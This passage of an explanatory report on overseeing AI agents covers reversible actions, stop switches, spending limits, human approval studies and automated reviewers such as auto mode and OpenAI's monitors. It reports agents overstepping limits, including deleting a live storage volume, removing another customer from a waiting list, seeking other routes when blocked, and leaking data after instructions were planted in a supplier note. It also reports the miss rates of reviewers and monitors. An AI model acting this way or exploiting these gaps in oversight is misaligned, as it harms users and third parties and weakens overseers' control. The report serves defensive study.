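Brokers also have a clear place to check orders, just before they enter the market. An agent may be able to act through a command line, a browser and an email account, and each needs its own control. Knight's faulty code only repeated the same mistake, but an agent that is blocked may look for another way to finish its task. Knight could also sell the shares it had bought by mistake, although at a loss, whereas a company can't take back confidential information that its agent has sent to a stranger.

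### Keeping actions reversible

Delays and backups let an agent work freely while giving people time to correct it. IMDA contrasts scheduling meetings, which an agent can easily reschedule, with emailing people outside the organisation, which is harder to reverse. It warns that a change may also be hard to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale.

Some services enforce a delay themselves. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours before it deletes a volume. The delay works only if someone notices the pending deletion in that time and the agent can't skip the wait. Backups are similarly little help if the agent's credential can delete them. Restoring a nightly backup can also lose up to a day of work, which at 40 changes an hour is as many as 960 changes, including all the correct ones.

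Dayos, which sells AI automation to businesses, decided how much freedom to give its own IT support agent by scoring each type of request on how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer audits a selection of them later. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

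Dayos regards everything in the first group as fully reversible, but this is doubtful for access requests. If the agent gives an employee access to salary records by mistake, Dayos can withdraw the access but can't make the employee forget what they read.

Reversing an action may also require someone else's cooperation. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government security agency, described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user had asked for. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it. A backup of the user's files would not have restored the other customer's place.

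### What a stop has to reach

Closing the window in which an agent is running may leave much of its work going. A full stop has to reach:

- **The harness**, or it may simply call the model again, as in Relux Works' polling case.
- **Subagents**, including any that other subagents started.
- **Queued and scheduled jobs**, including scripts the agent has launched, which can run without the model.
- **Credentials**, including any the agent created or copied. Someone has to cancel these with the service that accepts them.

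The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum* warns that access can remain when organisations don't shut agents down properly. Short-lived credentials help because any that people overlook will soon expire.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause problems. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent only two invitations. They suggest that the agent prepare a fallback before it starts, such as a script that tells the two people that the meeting may not happen. Preparing a fallback gets harder as tasks grow more complicated, and the cleanup might require another agent. They also argue that an agent should not be able to interfere with its own shutdown, and that the data centre's operator might need the power to stop it if the user can't or won't.

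In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt doubt that stop switches will always work, because someone has to specify in advance which events should trigger them, and agents often work in situations that nobody anticipated. Rollbacks need a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once an agent has done something irreversible.

The objection to stop switches is strongest when the trigger describes a particular kind of failure. A spending cap doesn't have to describe one. Nobody had to predict a damaged ledger entry to decide that a job should not make 15,000 paid calls. But someone still has to choose the right thing to count, and a person with a manual switch has to notice the problem before using it. The objection to rollbacks is harder to answer and is a reason for delaying irreversible actions.

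The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them, but the Act doesn't clearly require deployers to implement the providers' oversight measures.

### How limits fail

People loosen limits that get in their way. Most of the Codex users who lost their home folders had turned off the sandbox. A firm might raise a cap from 500 calls to 5,000 for one large job and never lower it. It could avoid this by making every increase expire when the job ends. Some software also starts with loose settings. IMDA describes OpenClaw's default settings as permissive and advises users to tighten them, then test the limits by attempting actions that they should block.

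Actions that are harmless separately can do harm together. An agent with a $100 limit on each refund could pay the same customer $90 thirty times. A daily limit on the total refunded to each customer would stop this. An agent that can read customer records and send email can leak the records without exceeding either permission, so preventing the leak requires a rule about using the two together. The harness could, for example, block outside email for the rest of a task once the agent has read a confidential record. But an agent that answers customers' account questions by email could not work under that rule, because it needs both permissions.

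IMDA recommends *taint tracing*, which means mapping how untrusted data could move through a system, to find dangerous paths before deployment. This is easier for an agent with a few fixed tools than for one that can operate any program on a computer.

Limits on individual agents may also fail to limit a group. A cap of 500 calls holds one accounting agent to about $1,700. But if that agent started subagents that started their own, as in the earlier example, the resulting 121 agents could together spend about $200,000 without any of them exceeding its cap. Knight similarly had limits for some trading groups but no automatic limit for the whole firm.

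Subagents can instead share the original agent's budget. An agent with 500 calls might give 100 to each of three subagents and keep 200. Any agents a subagent starts would use part of its 100, so the total can't exceed 500, however many agents there are. But one subagent may run out while another has calls left, so the harness needs a way to move calls between them.

These limits work when one organisation controls all the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish that case from shared platforms, where several organisations agree on rules, and from the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. A firm can limit what its own agents buy from a supplier. But if a hundred firms' agents overload the same supplier, only the supplier or a shared rule can limit the total.

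### What governments recommend

Singapore's digital ministry launched IMDA's framework at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

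IMDA asks deployers to assess an agent's risks and set its limits before using it, but leaves the size of each limit to them. The assessment should cover what data the agent can reach, whether it can change anything and whether someone can undo its actions. For OpenClaw, IMDA advises using several agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access. That reduces the harm any one agent can do, but makes shared budgets and an up-to-date list of agents more important.

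In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise against giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and say agents should ideally be used only for low-risk tasks, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. In July, ASD (2026) also called for explicit limits on what agents can plan and carry out on their own, and for ways to interrupt them.

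The two sets of advice differ most on risky work. A firm that followed the joint guidance closely would probably not let an agent run its payroll, which involves both sensitive data and large payments. IMDA presents Terminal 3's payroll agent as an example of how an agent can do this work within strict limits. The case study describes those limits in detail but doesn't report how often they blocked a payment or whether any mistakes got past them.

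## Human approval before an action

Some actions are too useful to forbid and too risky to run automatically. A shop may want its agent to pay large refunds, for example, but only when they are justified. At an *approval point*, the agent must stop until a person says yes or no. This protects the shop only if that person recognises a bad request. In an experiment with 1,053 people, 86% approved a command that was clearly dangerous.

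### How an approval point works

When a rule requires approval for an action, the harness holds it and shows a person the request. The action runs only if the person agrees.

The model often writes the description of the action that the person is asked to approve, so a dangerous command can arrive with a reassuring explanation. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that the harness display its own reason for stopping the action above the agent's description. The harness should also never answer an approval request automatically. Stopping the agent should cancel every open request, because otherwise someone who finds yesterday's request on their phone could approve a step in a task that has already ended.

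If the agent changes an action after a person has approved it, for example by raising the amount of a refund, the harness should request approval again.

### What the reviewer needs

Many approval prompts show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or inadequate user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking them. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

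Even a clear approval request can hide a problem if it shows only one step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule.

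The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests. Each of 80 volunteers used one of them to make 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
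| The same facts, with a statement of the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version would show the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The further gain from organising them could be due to chance, since the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. People also took twice as long over the better requests as over the short description, and refused legitimate work slightly more often.

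Reviewers need time and the freedom to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and an end to targets that reward output volume. They also want reviewers who don't benefit from the approval. Programmers who use coding agents rarely meet that condition, because the person who answers the approval prompt is usually the one waiting for the work.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The researchers suggest letting people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. If a user rejects one command to delete a database, the agent may look for another way to delete it, but telling the agent to leave the database alone rules out every way.

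### The 1,053-tester study

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated reviewer would replace most permission prompts in its coding agent by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment Anthropic used to support the change. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about their approvals.

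Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a model that judges each action in place of a person.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
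|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six commands that the automated reviewer missed. If either could have blocked a command, together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person who reviewed like these testers would therefore have raised the automated reviewer's block rate by less than one percentage point.

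Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit may explain the decline, but they can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They may have been careless because they had no code or customers of their own to lose, or more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic's data on real sessions are consistent with the experiment's results. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

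Using one planted command per tester kept people from becoming suspicious after the first, but it also means the study can't show whether they would have learned from a mistake. The fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, not the same people as they tired. Testers who clicked quickly may also have seen more prompts, so some of the fall could be due to differences in who reached the 50th prompt.

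Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the automated reviewer blocked harmless commands in the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company also had a product decision to defend, which could have biased the experiment. Still, the sampling error on the testers' result is about two percentage points, and only a very large bias could explain a 75-point gap.

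### Prompts and plans in everyday use

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The tester study is more informative because the right answer was known.

A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either switched them off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If people in everyday work caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were prompted about, as the testers did, and such commands were spread evenly across sessions, they would catch only about 10% of all dangerous commands, because a quarter would never reach a prompt.

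Users can also write *allow-rules*, which let a type of command run without approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command to a language interpreter such as Python, though it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. The second kind of rule is nearly as permissive as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

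Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not always review its requests for approval as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, so awareness of the risk may not be enough to change the habit.

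In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The survey and Anthropic's experiment involved different people, but the gap between 47.7% in the survey and 13.6% in the experiment is a reason to test reviewers instead of asking them how carefully they read.

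Users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan usually comes before the work starts, describes the whole approach in ordinary language, and leaves the user time to change it. A permission prompt interrupts work in progress, and refusing it may delay a task the user wants finished.

This gap suggests asking for approval of the plan first and saving later prompts for steps that the plan didn't settle. It doesn't show that people catch 39% of dangerous plans, because they may reject a plan when they prefer another design or have remembered a requirement. Some harmful actions also never appear in a plan. PocketOS's agent was fixing mismatched credentials when it decided to delete a storage volume, so a plan approved at the start might not have included the deletion. Approval of a plan should therefore cover only the steps it describes,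 and the agent should ask again before departing from it.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Turan's simulation, in which sending every action for review let more dangerous ones through, uses a formula for the reviewer's reliability, r, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action. The reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first C requests. After that,

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (requests − C))

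With C = 25, reliability falls by two percentage points with each request after the 25th. It is 60% at the 45th request and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

Turan applied the formula to 125 coding actions, 83 of which were labelled as needing approval or blocking. A model scored the risk of each action, and those that scored above a threshold went to the reviewer.

A dangerous action can get through because the software scores it as safe or because the reviewer is too tired to stop it. Sending the reviewer every action, instead of only the riskiest 64%, prevents the first kind of miss but raises the number of requests from 80 to 125. After the 65th request, the reviewer stops only one dangerous action in five, and the extra harmless requests push some dangerous ones past that point.

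| C, the number of requests before reliability falls | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The reviewer's capacity matters more here than the choice of threshold. By the same formula, if dangerous actions were spread evenly among 80 requests, one reviewer with C = 25 would miss about 36% of the dangerous actions sent for review. Two fresh reviewers with 40 requests each would miss about 6%. This supports rotating reviewers and giving them breaks, provided that people recover as quickly as the calculation assumes.

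The finding that sending every action for human approval is worse follows largely from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan didn't fit to data from real people. Also, two-thirds of the actions in the study were dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work.

The blocking rate of Anthropic's testers fell by about 70% over a long session, roughly comparable to the 80% fall built into Turan's formula. But the testers started at about 17%, while the reviewer in the formula starts at 100%. Sending people like the testers fewer requests would help only a little unless something also made them read the early ones.

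### Experiments in which people did better

People caught far more bad requests in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. People who had to decide whether to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, and 94.1% of the required actions still went ahead.

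A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven overreaches. They blocked 53.9%, so seeing fewer requests didn't make them noticeably more careful. However, participants had little time to tire, since they saw at most 18 requests in a session of about 11 minutes.

A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each category, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaches they were asked about. In total, they blocked only about 40% of overreaches. People in all three groups still reported feeling a high degree of control. The experiment can't show why the third group approved more, but it shows that "ask" only postpones a decision. A "never" rule for private information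 would have blocked every overreach of that kind without stopping any required action, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how programmers check finished work. In the study, 36 programmers used a coding agent that sometimes introduced errors the available tests didn't catch. They fixed 27.8% of these errors in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had turned out. Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% and beginners 16.7%. Confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed an error, because they were highly confident in 79% of the cases where they had missed it.

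| Experiment | How common the bad cases were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, first round | One hidden error in three tasks | 27.8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Half of requests | 45.0% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, second round | One hidden error in three tasks | 51.4% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Seven in 18 actions | 59.6% |
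| Hossain and colleagues, statement of overall effect | Half of requests | 75.8% |

People did best when bad cases were common, they had few decisions to make and the request explained the consequences. The experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each condition contributed. The better results may be hard to reproduce at work, where nearly every request is harmless, so reviewers have little reason to expect a bad one.

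A recent failure can make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. In the programming study, people caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that planted errors could keep reviewers alert as well as test them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a break or retraining for reviewers who miss planted errors.

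Review can also save time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied long tasks in which an early mistake spoils the later steps. If an agent goes wrong at step 3 of 30 and the user looks only at the end, the agent may have to redo 28 steps. A check after step 10 would reduce that to eight. Their model places checks to minimise the expected total time, including the time to find and correct errors. In a test with 48 people, checks during the task cut completion time by 13.54% compared with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. Because the model minimises time rather than harm, it might not put a check before a rare but disastrous action.

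People who watch an agent can also protect themselves by stopping it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), human oversight helped agents avoid manipulative website designs, mainly because participants ended tasks when the agent did something unexpected, which left some tasks unfinished. Participants also missed some of the agent's actions because they had to divide their attention between its written plan and the screen.

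Improving the display people use to check an agent's work doesn't always improve their decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study's 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In the researchers' earlier studies, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

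### Where approval belongs

Asking for approval is worthwhile when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of the interruption:

expected benefit = chance the action is wrong × chance the person catches it × loss that nobody could undo later

Suppose a check takes 33 seconds, or about $1.10 of an engineer's time at $120 an hour, and one action in a thousand is wrong. If the engineer catches 76% of wrong actions, the check pays for itself when the avoidable loss from a wrong action is above about $1,500. If the engineer catches only 13.6%, the loss has to be above about $8,100. Poor review therefore justifies requiring approval for fewer actions, unless the deployer can improve the review.

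The formula favours asking about four kinds of step:

- **Irreversible steps**, such as deleting data that has no separate backup. Nobody can repair the loss after a later review.
- **Costly steps**, such as a large payment. Even a small chance of catching a mistake can be worth the interruption.
- **Outward-facing steps**, such as emailing a customer or publishing a post. Outsiders may act on the message before anyone can correct it.
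- **Scope-changing steps**, such as using a credential or contacting a person that the task didn't mention. These are more likely to be mistakes, and the user knows whether they were part of the request.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement, in which a person previews the plan and then confirms steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope. It also recommends making actions reversible where possible, which removes one reason to ask for confirmation. For example, the agent can draft an email instead of sending it.

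Practitioners already look more closely at many of the same steps. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. By contrast, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. Prompts about routine reading would distract people from the requests they want to examine, although reading confidential data may still need to be restricted.

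According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that letting its coding agent act freely inside a sandbox cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. Giving the agent this freedom is safe only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly.

A deployer also shouldn't ask people to approve actions that nobody ought to approve. In the same practitioner survey, 56.1% of respondents said they would never give an agent full administrator access. A firm with that policy should block the access, because an approval prompt gives a tired employee a chance to grant it by mistake.

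At PocketOS, the approval point should have been just before the deletion. The request should have included the volume's name, the fact that it held live customer data, and a warning that its backups would also be deleted. A prompt that showed only the command might have had the same result as those in the tester study.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. That advice can be consistent with its experiment if owners of live systems read a few serious requests more carefully than testers read many routine ones. None of these experiments tested owners making real decisions about their own live systems, so how much better owners would do is unknown.

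### The Singapore Consensus and the EU AI Act

The 2026 Singapore Consensus also moves away from having humans approve every action, which its companion report on agents says becomes impossible as agents take longer and more complex series of actions. The report recommends that humans make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, along with monitoring, batch review and help from AI. It also cites the four triggers for approval in IMDA's framework: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries that the user has set.

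These triggers overlap with the four kinds of step above, but unusual behaviour is a useful addition. If a refund agent that normally pays 20 customers a day tries to pay 500, it may need a person's attention even if every payment is small. IMDA's list has no separate trigger for outward-facing steps, so a deployer would have to treat them as high-stakes or set a boundary for them.

The Consensus also supports *graduated autonomy*, under which an agent needs fewer approvals once it has proved reliable. A high approval rate doesn't prove reliability, however. People might approve 97% of an agent's requests because the agent is reliable or because they no longer read the requests. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train models on such approvals, the models could learn to produce confident, easily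 skimmed requests that people are even less likely to question. Independent checks of the agent's results would be better evidence for giving it more freedom.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and intervene. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so approval can be limited to selected points.

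An approval prompt gives a person the ability to override the agent, but it may do little for the other abilities. Anthropic's testers could refuse the dangerous command with a single click, and 910 of them approved it. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance rules barely address whether people can realistically meet such demands at each decision. A deployer could find out whether its own reviewers can meet them by planting test requests.

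## Automated review of agent actions

If better models make agents cheaper and faster, they should do the same for automated reviewers. A firm whose agents take ten times as many actions could then run ten times as many checks without hiring anyone. The argument that agents are outpacing oversight is based on the assumption that checking an action takes human time.

OpenAI's code reviewer shows the scale that automated review can reach. It checks pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 a day from outside the company, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). At 10 minutes each, reviewing that many by hand would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour days.

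Trębacz and colleagues argue that checking code can take less computation than writing it, because a few well-chosen tests may be enough to find a fault, while writing a correct change may take a broad search. Their automated reviewer found a large share of known serious problems using a small fraction of the tokens it took to write the code. However, when they cut its token budget, its performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people. The test also covered only problems that people had already confirmed, so it couldn't show what both people and the reviewer had missed.

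### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reviews actions before they run. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, it works in six steps:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a check. So do commands that the user's own narrow allow-rules cover. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.
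2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because programmers can review and reverse them later.
3. Every other action, such as a shell command or a web request, goes to a quick filter. This is a model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the model considers it again and writes out its reasoning. The action runs if this reasoned check clears it.
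5. If the check blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the harness ends the run.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results from its tools. A persuasive explanation could lead the reviewer to approve a bad action, and a tool result could contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions. When Anthropic showed the reviewer only the tool calls, fewer dangerous actions got through, but the reviewer blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

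If an agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never named that job, a reviewer that doesn't see tool results can't tell whether the agent looked the ID up or invented it.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic measured the quick filter alone and then the two checks together.

| Test | Cases | Quick filter alone | With the reasoned check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (false alarms) | 10,000 actions from staff sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
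| Overeager actions allowed (misses) | 52 from real sessions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks allowed (misses) | 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoned check is applied only to actions the filter has flagged, so it can release an action but can't catch one that the filter let through. It therefore reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Without the reasoned check, auto mode would be hard to use. An agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions at a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

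The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. If overreach that people fail to notice is also harder for a model to detect, the true rate is higher.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might try to overwrite the code's history. That action is related to the request, but the user never agreed to it. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

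Models can judge permission well when someone has written it down. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept each operation the same and changed only the evidence that permitted it. For instance, a refund might be acceptable under a current delegation but not after someone has revoked that delegation. Two of the eight reviewers judged all 160 cases correctly. Those cases came with a written policy and a record of who had granted what, while a remark like "clean up the PR" provides neither. Deployers might reduce misses by recording permissions explicitly, though the study didn't test this with auto mode.

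### Auto mode in real sessions

Auto mode is now the default mode on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic supported the change with the study of 1,053 testers and its comparison of flagged sessions. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't requested.

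The sessions took place in May and June 2026 on accounts that had opted in to sharing data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant a severity score of at least 7, a level of harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

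These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Then about 6 in 10,000 manual sessions and 7 in 10,000 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates.

Anthropic also worked with two outside testers. One of them, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about the systems it was protecting, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

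None of Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts to attack Anthropic's latest models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. But such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time without a reviewer, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without the reviewer and 5.83% with it, a fall of about 70%.

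### A test on 128 ambiguous requests

Auto mode's worst result comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Claude Code 128 routine requests that left something unclear, such as which old computing jobs to cancel. They decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to change for each request. The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe changes, a miss rate of 81%, and blocked about 20% of the safe ones.

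More than a third of the changes were of kinds that auto mode allows without a check. Of the changes it did check, the reviewer missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used different work. Anthropic collected overreach from ordinary sessions, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items next to each other. If a user says "cancel my old jobs" and the queue contains several jobs with similar names, the reviewer needs information about who owns each job. It had the request and the command, but not the contents of the queue.

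The researchers ran each request once, using a single model as the agent and another to judge the changes. A person who checked 50 of those judgements agreed with 44. Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information about its surroundings, so repeating the test could produce different results.

Auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on the type of danger:

| Dangerous actions in the test | Share that auto mode missed |
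|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic's changes | 7% |
| Commands planted in the tester study | 11% |
| Overeager actions from real sessions | 17% |
| Unsafe changes after ambiguous requests | 81% |

It did best when the action looked dangerous in itself and worst when the danger depended on what the user had meant.

### Showing the reviewer what a command does

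An automated reviewer that sees only a command can misjudge its effects, just as a person can. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files. Projects define this command differently, so in one project it deletes only those files, while in another it also deletes the source code.

The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox with no network access. The reviewer then reads a short report of what changed. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state.

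In a test on 682 coding tasks, harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no reviewer, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. The researchers ran auto mode with other companies' models, so the result reflects auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic's customers use. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer with Caper and kept the same models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

Seeing the effects also reduced false alarms. On another set of tasks, a model that read only the conversation and the command blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions, compared with 1.0% when it also read the report of effects. The method works only for changes that a sandbox can contain and reverse, so it would suit file deletions much better than payments or emails.

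### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that reviews its staff's coding agents after each session, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole record, including the agent's reasoning, and within 30 minutes rates the severity of any risky conduct.

AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months, covering more than 99.9% of the traffic. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts that were sent to people, many of them because of deliberate tests. No session received the highest rating.

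A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for a small team to investigate properly. But the delay limits how much harm the system can prevent. If an agent deletes a database in the first minute of a four-hour session, the alert may come four and a half hours later, too late to stop the deletion.

The system flagged every case that employees had reported, along with others they hadn't. However, OpenAI could not say what share of misbehaviour the system missed.

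Another OpenAI reviewer, Auto-review, checks actions before they run. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agents found a safer way to continue, and after the other three they stopped to ask the user.

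Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three. At the same rate, the OpenClaw project's 250,000 daily requests would produce about 75 questions for a person. At 1.5 minutes each, answering those questions would take less than two hours, while reviewing every request would take 6,250 hours. However, auto-review missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions, and Trębacz and colleagues caution that it doesn't guarantee security.

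### What still gets through

The earlier formula for unchecked harmful actions, p × (N − C), depends on C, the number that people can check. If a model checks every action instead, the formula becomes

harmful actions let through = N × p × miss rate

The result no longer depends on human capacity, but it still grows in proportion to N. The table assumes that one checked action in 10,000 is dangerous and uses Anthropic's error rates of 17% and 0.4%.

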